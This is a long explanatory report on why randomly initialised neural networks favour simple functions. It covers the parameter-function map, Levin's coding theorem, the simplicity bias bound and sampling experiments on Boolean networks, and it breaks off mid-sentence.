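# The parameter-function map and the bias of random neural networks towards simple functions

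## What is the parameter-function map, and what is claimed about it?

The parameter-function map of a neural network takes each setting of the network's parameters (the weights and biases adjusted in training) to the function the network computes with that setting. A great many settings compute the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that functions with short descriptions take up exponentially more of the parameter space than functions with long ones. On this view, a network is biased towards simple functions even before training. They offered this bias as an answer to the old question of why large networks work on new data at all.

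### The generalization puzzle

A network that classifies images learns from a training set, which is a list of images with their correct labels. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. A network generalizes when it also labels unseen images correctly, which researchers measure on a test set kept out of training. Statisticians have long expected models with more parameters than data points to overfit, because such models can fit chance patterns in their sample. Yet neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and many of them generalize well.

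Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the problem clearer with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, without the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. The network fit every training image and labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again fit every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. Training on the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

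Zhang and colleagues' network had ample capacity to fit its training data. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, as in their experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their network had.

Classical learning theory ties the gap between training error and test error to the capacity of the class of functions that a learner can return. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that SGD is not confined to a low-capacity part of what the network can express, because it would then have failed to fit the random labels. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a small gap for low-capacity classes but leaves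 open what happens with other classes. The theory therefore doesn't explain the good performance on real labels.

An interpolating network is one that fits every training example. Any two interpolating networks agree on the training set, so they can differ only on other inputs. CIFAR10 has 10,000 test images, which can be labeled in 10^10,000 ways, and nearly all of these labelings are wrong on about 90% of the images. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ask why training finds one of the very few functions that generalize when so many have zero training error. Whatever makes training favor some of these functions over others is the network's inductive bias.

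Zhang and colleagues looked to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to explain why neural networks generalize. In linear models, SGD that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) among those that fit the training data exactly. But the norm predicts generalization poorly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one way of preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked instead at the parameter-function map, which is in place before training starts.

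### From parameters to functions

Let Θ be the set of allowed parameter settings and F the set of functions that the network can express. The parameter-function map is then

M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ,

where f_θ is the function that the network computes with parameters θ. "Function" means no more than the full list of outputs, one for each input. Two networks with quite different weights that give every input the same label compute the same function. For photographs the list of all possible inputs is hopelessly long, so Mingard and colleagues restrict it to the images in the training and test sets and treat two networks as equal if their labels agree there.

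Some of the redundancy comes from symmetries. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. So does doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron (one that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) and halving the weights that lead out of it. These symmetries apply equally to every function, so they make the map many-to-one but not uneven. Any unevenness must come from something else, perhaps because the weights can change much more for some functions than for others before a label flips.

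The prior over functions, P(f), measures the unevenness. It is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] P_par(θ) dθ.

Here P_par is the distribution from which the parameters are drawn, and the bracket equals 1 if θ produces f and 0 otherwise. If P_par is uniform over a box, P(f) is the fraction of the box's volume where the parameters produce f. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, but P(f) depends only on the architecture and how its parameters are drawn, not on anyone's beliefs.

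Studying P(f) directly requires functions that are few and short enough to write down. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network that computes Boolean functions, taking seven bits as input and returning one. Seven bits can form 2^7 = 128 different inputs, so if the inputs are listed in a fixed order, each function is a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, giving it 2,001 weights and biases for a problem with at most 128 examples, and the researchers checked that it could express almost all of the functions. Mingard and colleagues compare the system's role to that of the Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet in physics.

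The puzzle also arises in this small system. Suppose a network trains on 64 of the 128 inputs. The training data doesn't constrain the other 64 outputs, so 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) fit it exactly. A learner that picked one of these functions uniformly at random would get half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

### A map small enough to count by hand

An even smaller example, constructed for this report, allows a complete count. A single threshold unit with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 parameter settings. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs.

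| Function | Outputs on inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Settings (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0000 | 12 |
| Constant 1 | 1111 | 4 |
| Eleven others, such as AND (0001), OR (0111) and "copy x1" (0011) | various | 1 each |
| XOR, XNOR, NAND | 0110, 1001, 1110 | 0 |

If parameter settings are drawn uniformly, the prior probability of constant 0 is 12/27, or 44%. The two constant functions together account for 59% of the parameter settings, compared with 12.5% if the settings were split evenly among the 16 functions.

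The toy map is uneven, but it gives only a hint of a preference for simple functions. Constant 0 and constant 1 are equally simple, yet constant 0 appears three times as often because a sum of exactly zero counts as 0. The eleven functions in the middle tie exactly, although "copy x1" is shorter to state than "x1 and not x2". XOR and XNOR are missing because no single threshold unit can compute them. NAND is missing only because the grid is coarse: w1 = w2 = −1 with b = 1.5 would produce it.

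It also shows what data do to a prior. Let the training set S consist of two examples: input 00 has label 0, and input 11 has label 0. Four functions fit, namely constant 0 (12 settings), "x1 and not x2" (one), "x2 and not x1" (one) and XOR (none). The probability that a random setting fits S is therefore 14/27. This quantity is the marginal likelihood, P(S), the summed prior of all functions that fit the data. The Bayesian posterior P(f|S) keeps the functions that fit and rescales them to sum to one:

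P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

Constant 0 now has posterior probability 12/14, or 86%, the next two functions have 7% each, and XOR has zero. Guess-and-check, which draws settings at random until one fits the data, would return the functions with these probabilities. The data rule out some functions but don't change the relative odds of the rest, which come entirely from the prior. The prior helps if the right answer is constant 0, which guess-and-check usually finds after two examples, but not if it is XOR, which guess-and-check never finds.

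SGD instead starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. It doesn't necessarily find each function with probability proportional to that function's share of the parameter settings that fit the training data.

### What makes a function simple

When a function is written as a string of bits, a standard measure of how simple it is is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of 128 zeros has a very short program, and so does "01" repeated 64 times. For a record of 128 coin tosses, the shortest program almost always has to contain the whole string and print it. Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand 128-bit strings can have such a program.

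K depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. If one language can run an interpreter for another, then any program in the second becomes a program in the first once the interpreter is added, which increases its length by a fixed amount. This added length hardly matters for very long strings, but for the 128-bit strings of the Boolean system it may be as large as the differences in complexity that one wants to measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more generally that one encoding can make a hypothesis short while another makes it long, and that nothing in a learning problem determines which encoding to use.

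No algorithm can compute K for every string, because ruling out all shorter programs would require waiting for programs that may never halt. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that any actual predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length, not to K itself. Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly use Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which is based on the number of distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in the string. Such estimates are written K̃. The researchers acknowledge that the LZ estimate depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed, even though that order is not part of the function. They found that other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, also correlate with P(f).

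### The claim, taken apart

The paper by Valle Pérez and colleagues, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019, has its conclusion in its title. They call the bias of the map "the fundamental source of regularization" in deep networks. That conclusion combines four claims:

1. The prior P(f) is very uneven.
2. It favours simple functions.
3. Training inherits the preference.
4. The preference explains generalization, because real data are simple.

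A reader can accept some of these and reject others, and the evidence for them differs in kind and in strength.

Unevenness is the easiest claim to check, at least in small systems, where one can draw parameters many times and count how often each function appears. In the Boolean network, the counts spanned as many orders of magnitude as the number of draws could reveal. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats differences of this size as established. For networks that classify photographs, individual functions are far too rare to count, so researchers have to rely on approximations.

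In this literature, "simplicity bias" means that P(f) tends to be larger for functions with shorter descriptions. This claim goes further than saying the prior is uneven, since a map could be just as uneven but favour functions with no short description. The support for simplicity bias comes partly from measured correlations between P(f) and K̃, and partly from a theoretical upper limit on how probable a complex output can be. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that this limit does not by itself prove that any bias exists.

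Simplicity bias is about the probabilities of individual functions. A random network can be far more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one and still usually compute something complex, because complex functions are so much more numerous. Mingard and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If the prior falls as 2^(−K), it cancels this growth, and every level of complexity has a similar total probability. If the prior falls more slowly, complex functions are more probable in total, even though each one is improbable. The right notion of simplicity is also unsettled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether networks minimize some precise measure of complexity, and if so, whether it is Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, weight norm or something else.

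To extend their claim from random networks to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues make an assumption they label informal: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." If this holds, SGD finds functions in roughly the proportions of the Bayesian posterior, so the prior also influences which functions training finds. They compared SGD with the posterior in the Boolean network, found close agreement with some scatter, and called for much further work. The assumption could be false even if the prior is exactly as they describe, since an optimizer might add a strong bias of its own.

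The explanation of generalization needs a premise about the world as well as the three about networks. A bias towards simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple, and in the Boolean experiments the network generalized badly when the target was complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues think that real-world problems tend to be far from random, which is plausible for photographs of cats and ships. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the explanation depends most on this premise, even though it is the one least argued for. Classical theorems link the low capacity of a class of functions to good generalization, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. They suspect that invoking Occam's razor makes a substantive assumption about data look like a principle of method.

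Valle Pérez and colleagues also aim to explain only the bulk of generalization, leaving aside the few percentage points of accuracy that practitioners gain from better training tricks. Mingard and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2018 paper, address why such flexible models generalize at all, but not how to make a good one better. They concede that researchers in the earlier work usually could not vary the strength of the simplicity bias, and so could not rule out that some other property of the networks was responsible for the good performance.

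## Why would random inputs tend to produce simple outputs?

Random typing produces simple results far more often when a computer runs the text as a program than when the text is printed on a page. Suppose a monkey types 1,000 characters on a typewriter with 50 keys. Every possible page has the same probability, 1 in 50^1000, whether it is gibberish or "ab" repeated 500 times. Now suppose the keys are connected to a computer that runs the text as soon as it forms a complete program. In Python, `print("ab"*500)` takes 15 characters, so the probability that the monkey's first 15 characters are this program is 1 in 50^15. That is 50^985 times the probability of typing the page itself. The computer makes gibberish almost no more likely, because gibberish rarely has a program shorter than itself.

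*Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2018) uses the digits of π to distinguish the probability of typing a string at random from the probability of typing a program that prints it. The digits look random, but a short formula generates as many of them as one likes, so a randomly typed program is more likely to produce a long run of them than random typing is.

### Levin's coding theorem

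In 1974 Leonid Levin proved a precise version of this for universal Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can run any program. Let coin tosses supply the bits of the program, and let P(x) be the probability that the machine prints x and stops. No valid program may be the beginning of another one, so the machine can tell where a program ends. A program of length l then comes up with probability 2^(−l), and P(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that print x. Levin's coding theorem is

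2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)),

where O(1) stands for a constant that depends on the machine but not on x.

The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so random coin tosses produce it with probability 2^(−K(x)). Other programs that print x can only add to this, so it is a lower bound on the probability of x. The upper bound is harder to prove, because a string with no short program might still have a huge number of long ones whose probabilities add up. Levin showed that any string with a high total probability must also have a short program. Together, the two bounds imply that a string with K = 20 is 2^100 times as probable as one with K = 120, up to a constant factor.

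Ray Solomonoff had earlier built a theory of prediction on this kind of probability, but scientists rarely apply the theorem to real systems. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) give some reasons in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. K is uncomputable, and nobody knows how large the constant is. Most maps in science are also not universal machines, since they turn every input into an output and can't run arbitrary programs. The paper therefore derives a weaker result that keeps only the upper bound.

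### An upper limit for ordinary maps

Let g be a map with 2^n inputs, and let P(x) now be the fraction of inputs that g sends to the output x. For a neural network, an input to g is a setting of the parameters, and x is the function the network computes with those parameters.

The derivation shows that an output with high probability has a short description. Given g and n, a short program can run g on every input and list all the outputs with their probabilities. This could take extremely long, but K measures only a program's length, not its running time. The program doesn't mention x, so its length is the same for every output.

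It remains to pick x out of the list. A Shannon-Fano-Elias code does this with short codewords for probable outputs and long ones for improbable outputs. Lay the outputs end to end along a line from 0 to 1, and give each a segment as long as its probability. An output with P(x) = 2^(−10), or one in 1,024, gets a segment of length 1/1,024, and 11 binary digits are enough to specify a point inside it. In general the codeword has about log2(1/P(x)) + 1 digits. The listing program and the codeword together print x, so

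K(x|g,n) ≤ log2(1/P(x)) + O(1),

where K(x|g,n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when g and n come for free. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|g,n)+O(1)).

Counting the outputs gives the same result. At most 1,024 outputs can have a probability of 2^(−10) or more, so ten bits can identify any one of them. An output that needs 100 bits beyond the constant can't be among them, and its probability is at most about 2^(−99).

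This limit still depends on the map. Dingle and colleagues remove the dependence with the inequality K(x) ≤ K(x|g,n) + K(g) + K(n) + O(1), which holds because one way to describe x is to describe the map g and the input size n first, then describe x given both. If g and n have short descriptions compared with x, then K(x|g,n) is close to K(x), and the limit depends only on the output.

Up to this point the argument is a proof. The last step is an assumption, which the researchers call an ansatz. They replace K with a computable estimate K̃ and let two constants absorb the unknown terms. The result is the simplicity bias bound,

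P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b),

with a > 0. The constants depend on the map and on the choice of estimate, but not on x.

Nobody has shown that the unknown terms are small in systems of practical size, where they could in principle outweigh the differences between outputs. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, say it isn't entirely clear to them why the predictions work so well. They note that computer scientists and physicists often apply results proved for infinite systems to finite ones, and they treat the theory as a source of predictions to test. On this reading, the coding argument makes the bound plausible, but confidence that it holds for a particular map has to come from measurements.

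### Conditions and constants

The 2018 paper sets out five conditions on the map:

- It must be simple, so that K(g) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for typical outputs.
- It must have many more inputs than outputs. Otherwise P(x) has little room to vary.
- It must have many outputs, because the pattern is unclear in very small systems.
- It must be nonlinear, since a linear map gives no output an advantage over another.
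- It must not produce many pseudorandom outputs, which look patternless to a compression algorithm although a short program generates them.

A simple map can still produce complex outputs, because the complexity can come from the input. For example, the program that evaluates a neural network can be short, but it reads a long list of random weights.

The usual estimate K̃ for a binary string of length L uses a Lempel-Ziv algorithm to count the distinct patterns in the string, once reading forwards and once backwards. K̃ is the average of the two counts multiplied by log2(L). Strings of all zeros or all ones get the value log2(L), which is 7 for 128 bits.

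The slope a comes from a short argument. The most complex outputs need about log2(N_O) bits, where N_O is the number of outputs, since that is enough to give an output's position in a list of them all. The limit should therefore fall to about 1/N_O at the highest complexity. With b = 0, this gives

a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃(x).

In a financial model that the researchers tested, the outputs were all 2^40 strings of 40 bits, and the slope a was 0.60. The highest K̃ must then have been about 67, well above the 40 bits needed to write out any of the strings. Such overestimates are common for short strings, and the slope corrects for them. The default value of b is 0, but a small sample of outputs usually gives a better one. Predicting which of two outputs is more probable requires only their complexities, not a or b.

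### How close do outputs come to the limit?

An upper limit is of little use if most outputs fall far below it. Dingle and colleagues argued in 2018 that whether they do depends on how one picks the outputs. Many outputs picked uniformly from a list of all outputs will be far below the limit, but most outputs produced by random inputs will be near it, because probable outputs come up more often.

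The argument uses Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor. Write P0(x) for the limit, and consider the ratio P0(x)/P(x), which measures how far x falls short. Its average over random inputs is the sum of P(x) × P0(x)/P(x) over all outputs, which is just the sum of P0(x). Call this sum E. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/r, a random input produces an output with

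P(x) ≥ P0(x) / (E × r).

In the supplement to the 2019 preprint of *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020), Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis report that E was typically between 10 and 100 for the maps they measured. If E is 100, at least 90% of random inputs give an output within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. That is close when probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, but less so for the smallest maps they studied. One of these had 2^30 inputs, so its probabilities covered only about nine orders of magnitude, and a factor of 1,000 is a third of that range.

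### Tests, and a map that fails

The 2018 study compared the bound with four systems and with artificial maps built from matrices. The table gives the main cases, and its last column shows how uneven each map is. A smaller percentage means that fewer outputs account for half of all inputs.

| Map | Random input | Output | a | b | Outputs that take half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Sequence of 55 letters | Pattern of bonds | 0.32 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |
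| Model of a daily biological clock | 15 parameters | Rises and falls of a curve, as 50 bits | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Financial trading model | Random price movements | Above or below a threshold, as 40 bits | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6% |
| L-systems, a model of plant growth | Rules for drawing branches | Shape of the branches, as bits | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |
| Random 32 × 32 matrix | 32 bits | 32 bits | none | none | under 0.1% |

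In the first four systems, the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, at close to the predicted slope. The height of the line is weaker evidence than its slope, because the researchers set b from the sampled outputs. For the clock and the L-systems, they also took the number of outputs and the highest complexity from the maps. Very short RNA sequences, around ten letters long, showed the pattern much less clearly.

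Later tests have covered more kinds of systems. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) reports a similar decline for cubes that join into larger shapes, under three measures of complexity. The upper lines in that study were fitted to the data, so they support the exponential form but don't test the predicted slope.

The random matrix in the last row shows what happens when the map isn't simple. The map multiplies a string of 32 bits by a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, then replaces each negative component of the result with 0 and every other component with 1. Its outputs were as unevenly distributed as the RNA structures, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. Describing the matrix takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 bits, far more than the 32 bits of an output. The first version of the limit, with K(x|g,n), still applies,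 but a string that is easy to describe given the matrix may look quite random without it.

Dingle and colleagues then varied the complexity of the map. They built 25,000 matrices of 20 × 20 entries in which each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole matrix. Random inputs favoured simple outputs only when the first row was very simple. The researchers had no general theory of how simple the row must be for this bias to appear.

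The matrix map resembles a neural network layer because it also multiplies by weights and applies a threshold. But its weights are fixed and its data vary at random, while the parameter-function map has random weights and a fixed list of data points, so the failure of the random matrix doesn't carry over directly.

### Simple outputs that rarely appear

The bound keeps complex outputs improbable, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are probable. On a universal machine, a simple string always has a short program, and coin tosses will produce that program reasonably often. An ordinary map can't run every program, so few or none of its inputs may produce a string that has a short program on a universal machine. An extreme case is the XOR function ("the two inputs differ"), which is simple but has probability zero in a single threshold unit.

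Another example is a finite state transducer, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time and writes one symbol for each it reads. A string whose first half is all zeros and second half is all ones is simple, but a machine must count to the halfway point to produce such a string at any length. Counting takes more memory as the string gets longer, and a transducer's memory is fixed. Dingle and colleagues found that these strings have low probability in the transducers they studied.

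The 2020 paper connects these rare outputs to the inputs that produce them. Take an output x and any input p that leads to it. Given the map, one can describe p by first describing x and then giving p's position among all the inputs that produce x. There are P(x) × 2^n such inputs, so the position takes n − log2(1/P(x)) bits. Hence

K(p|g,n) ≤ K(x|g,n) + n − log2(1/P(x)) + O(1),

which rearranges to a lower bound on the probability:

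P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x|g,n) − [n − K(p|g,n)] + O(1)).

The term in square brackets is the number of bits saved by compressing p. It is close to zero for most inputs, since most strings have no short description. An output's probability can therefore be 10 bits, or a factor of about 1,000, below the upper limit only if every input that produces it is compressible by about 10 bits, and roughly one input in 1,000 is that compressible. More generally, outputs at least Δ bits below the limit have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1+O(1)), so random sampling seldom finds those far below the limit, even though there may be many of them.

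Testing the lower bound requires knowing the complexity of every input, so Dingle and colleagues (2020) used three maps small enough to enumerate: short RNA sequences, a transducer with 30-bit inputs, and a perceptron. The perceptron is a single threshold unit with seven binary inputs and 3-bit weights, which makes 2^24, or about 17 million, settings. Accounting for input complexity made the probabilities of the RNA structures and the transducer's outputs easier to predict. It helped less for the perceptron, the only neural network of the three. Two RNA structures had the same estimated complexity but differed in probability by a factor of about 560, because the rarer one relied on isolated bonds that seldom form. In a wider set of maps, including a two-layer neural network, the combined probability of outputs far below the limit fell roughly as predicted.

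Nearly every map that researchers have examined has some simple outputs that rarely occur. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, measured how much these outputs weaken predictions by guessing that the simpler output in a pair was more probable. For a transducer, the guess was right 79% of the time when random inputs generated the pairs, but only 63% when they picked the pairs uniformly from the list of outputs. Chance accuracy is 50%. For economic time series, RNA and random polynomials, accuracy was 78% to 82% with random inputs and 71% to 80% with uniform picks. The uniform figures for these three are probably too high, because the researchers had sampled only some of the possible outputs.

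A faulty measure of complexity doesn't easily explain such outputs. If the Lempel-Ziv algorithm missed a pattern, it would make a simple output look complex, and the output would appear above the limit instead of below it. A measure with too few distinct values could cause some of the spread, but Alaskandarani and Dingle think that much of it reflects biases of the particular map that are unrelated to complexity. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, twenty heads in a row have a probability of about 12%, while twenty tails have a probability of 10^(−20), even though both sequences are equally simple. In the economic data, a string of zeros followed by ones was about 1,000 times as probable as an equally simple string of ones with a single zero in the middle. Any steady rise produces the first pattern, whereas the second requires a single sharp dip.

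### A uniform map satisfies the bound too

A map that takes 138 bits as input and outputs the first 128 is simple and has many outputs, but it has no bias. Each output comes from 1,024 inputs, so every output has probability 2^(−128). The bound still holds. This probability is close to the limit for complex outputs, with K near 128, and far below it for simple ones. Since most 128-bit strings are complex, random inputs usually produce outputs whose probability is near the limit. Therefore, neither the bound nor the statistical argument about typical outputs can distinguish a strongly biased map from a uniform one.

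This example is linear, so the five conditions exclude it, but nonlinear maps can behave in the same way. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, studied the logistic map, a standard example from chaos theory that generates a sequence of numbers by the rule

x_(k+1) = μ x_k (1 − x_k).

In one experiment, the logistic map, x → μx(1 − x), was applied repeatedly, with the starting value and μ drawn at random a million times. The first 50 steps were discarded, and the next 25 numbers were turned into bits, with 1 for values of at least 0.5 and 0 for the rest. When μ was drawn from between 0 and 4, simple strings were much more probable than complex ones. When μ was fixed at 4, where nearly every starting value leads to chaos, the strings were almost uniformly distributed and the simplicity bias vanished. This happened even though the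 rule was just as simple and nonlinear, and there were still far more starting values than strings.

The Bernoulli map, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, shows no bias. Recording a 1 whenever the value is at least a half, and a 0 otherwise, gives the binary digits of the starting number, so a random start makes every 25-bit string equally likely. Bias can arise only if complex inputs can lose most of their information on the way to the output. Alaskandarani and Dingle therefore treat strong bias as a prerequisite for simplicity bias. Their rule of thumb is that the ratio of the highest output probability to the lowest should exceed the number of outputs.

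Even where the logistic map is biased, it is unclear how much of the bias the coding argument explains. For μ up to about 3.3, four-fifths of the range, the sequences settle into all zeros or all ones, which is reason enough to expect simple strings to dominate. Dingle and colleagues find it more notable that probability declines exponentially with complexity, close to the predicted line, but their fitted slope of −0.18 on a base-10 scale corresponds to a ≈ 0.6, shallower than the predicted a = 1. A sample of a million draws is too small to measure probabilities below one in a million, which may account for part of the gap. The researchers say they have not proven a direct link between these patterns and algorithmic information theory.

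### Do neural networks meet the conditions?

In an appendix that goes through the five conditions for the parameter-function map, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map is simple because a short procedure computes it. The procedure reads the parameters, puts them into the network, and evaluates the network on every input. For a reasonable architecture, the description of this procedure grows in length only with the logarithm of m, the number of input bits. A typical Boolean function of m bits takes about 2^m bits to write down, so for large m the map's description is negligible in comparison.

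The test system, however, has m = 7, so a typical function takes 128 bits to describe. That is equivalent to 16 characters of ordinary text, which is too short for a program that sets up and evaluates a network with two hidden layers. The proof therefore guarantees very little at this size. The bound may still work for the seven-bit network, but no one has derived it for a system this small.

The conditions on the numbers of inputs and outputs are easy to meet. If a computer stores each of the network's 2,001 parameters in 32 bits, there are 2^64,032 possible parameter settings and at most 2^128 functions. The map is also nonlinear. The researchers usually draw parameters uniformly, but any distribution with a short description would work, including the bell curves that practitioners use.

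Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the condition on pseudorandom outputs the least understood. They expect that neural networks will not reproduce the output of a good random-number generator. They also note that none of the functions they sampled combined high probability with high Lempel-Ziv complexity. This observation supports the bound as much as the condition, since such a function would violate the bound.

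The formula for a contains the number of functions and their highest complexity, but not the number of parameters. Once a network is large enough to express all 2^128 functions, adding more parameters should leave the limit roughly unchanged. Valle Pérez and colleagues see this as support for the theory, because it suggests that very large networks remain biased towards simple functions. But the formula also predicts the same limit for any two architectures that can express the same functions, even if one is strongly biased and the other is nearly uniform.

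## What does sampling random networks show?

The coding argument can't show whether a particular network is biased at all, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior of their seven-bit Boolean network directly. The procedure is:

1. Draw all the weights and biases at random, from a bell curve or a uniform distribution.
2. Run the network on each of the 128 possible inputs, and write 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise.
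3. Add one to the tally for the resulting 128-bit string.
4. Repeat many times, then divide each tally by the number of draws to estimate P(f).

They drew up to 10^10 settings to rank the functions by probability, and 10^8 to compare probability with complexity.

If all 2^128 functions were equally probable, the chance of drawing any function more than once in 10^10 draws would be about 1.5 in 10^19. In the experiment, some functions came up millions of times, so the prior of this network is very uneven.

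### The rank law

Suppose the functions are sorted by how often they appear, with the commonest at rank 1. The measured frequencies then fall roughly in proportion to one over the rank. Linguists know this pattern as Zipf's law, because the frequencies of words follow it too. For the Boolean network, the law is

P(rank) = 1 / (rank × ln N_O),

where N_O = 2^128 is the number of functions. The factor ln N_O makes the probabilities add up to one, since the sum of 1/r over all ranks up to N_O is close to ln N_O. Once the slope is fixed, nothing is left to fit.

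Since ln 2^128 is about 88.7, the law predicts a probability of about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.011% for the hundredth. Valle Pérez and colleagues plot the measured frequency of the most common function but don't give a number, so an exact comparison isn't possible. A proof in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) allows a rough check. When ReLU layers are added to a network without bias terms, the constant 0 function still has a probability of at least 1/128, or 0.78%. Bias terms usually raise this probability unless they are very small.

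*Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, a blog post by one of the researchers, describes another check, in which 10^7 random networks labelled 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The most common labelling had a probability of about 5%. If the rank law held for the 2^100 possible labellings, that probability would be 1.4%. The law thus seems to give the right order of magnitude for the most common labelling, but not an accurate value.

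Zipf's law can't hold exactly for the top two ranks if the parameters come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. Reversing the signs of the weights and bias in the last layer swaps the 0s and 1s in the function's output, so both versions of the function are equally probable. The two most probable functions, constant 0 and constant 1, must therefore tie, whereas Zipf's law makes rank 1 twice as probable as rank 2.

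Zipf's law fits well with simplicity bias. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and P(f) falls as 2^(−K), then a function of complexity K has a rank of around 2^K and a probability proportional to one over its rank. But Zipf's law doesn't imply simplicity bias. Ranking functions by frequency doesn't measure whether the common ones are simple, and the law appears in many systems, probably for different reasons.

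### From ten orders of magnitude to thirty-nine

An experiment with 10^10 draws can detect probabilities down to about 10^(−10). According to the rank law, about 110 million functions are at least that probable and together account for only 22% of the total probability. The remaining 78% belongs to functions too rare to measure individually.

If the law held for all 2^128 functions, the rarest would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−41). The probabilities would then span about 39 orders of magnitude, of which sampling has covered about eight.

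The probabilities would span nearly this range even if they didn't follow the rank law. The probabilities of all 2^128 functions must add up to one, so their average is 3 × 10^(−39), and at least one function must have a probability no higher than that. If the most common function has a probability of around 1%, the range is at least 36 orders of magnitude. But this argument doesn't determine the shape of the curve in between. The functions that sampling can't reach could follow the rank law, or they could all be about equally improbable.

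The perceptron, a single threshold unit, allows a partial test of the extrapolation because mathematicians know exactly how many functions it can express. With seven inputs, it can express about 8.4 billion. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 of these perceptrons and fitted a line to the ranked frequencies. The fitted probability fell as rank^(−0.85), somewhat more slowly than Zipf's law in its basic form. For the probabilities on this line to add up to one, there would have to be 7.63 billion functions, which is 91% of the true number.

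This agreement is partly luck, because the answer is very sensitive to the slope. The same calculation with the published coefficients, which are rounded to two decimal places, gives nearly 12 billion. The test also covers a much smaller gap, since the full list of perceptron functions is only 84 times as long as the sample. With five inputs, where the researchers could find every function, the curve departed from the power law at the highest ranks. The same could happen in a deeper network, where nobody can see the end of the list. For a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, which can express all 2^128 functions, the measured part of the curve was consistent with the basic rank law.

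### Functions seen only once or twice

A function that appears once in 10^8 draws gets an estimated probability of 10^(−8), however rare it really is. This creates an artificial row of points at the bottom of any plot of the results. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws and found the artefact at the lowest frequencies in each. They excluded functions seen only once from their main plots of probability against complexity.

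If the rank law holds, about 84% of 10^8 draws produce a function that no other draw produces. Half of these functions have a true probability below about 10^(−24), so the estimate of 10^(−8) is too high by 16 orders of magnitude or more. The error is much smaller for functions seen twice, whose true probability is on average half the estimate. Mingard and colleagues removed these as well from some of their 2019 plots.

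Removing the rarest functions makes the plots more accurate, but the remaining points account for a minority of the sampled networks. So a plot of P(f) against complexity mainly describes the functions that random networks produce unusually often.

### Measuring the complexity of 128 bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used the same Lempel-Ziv estimate that Dingle and colleagues had applied to RNA and other maps. Written as a formula for a string x of n bits, it is

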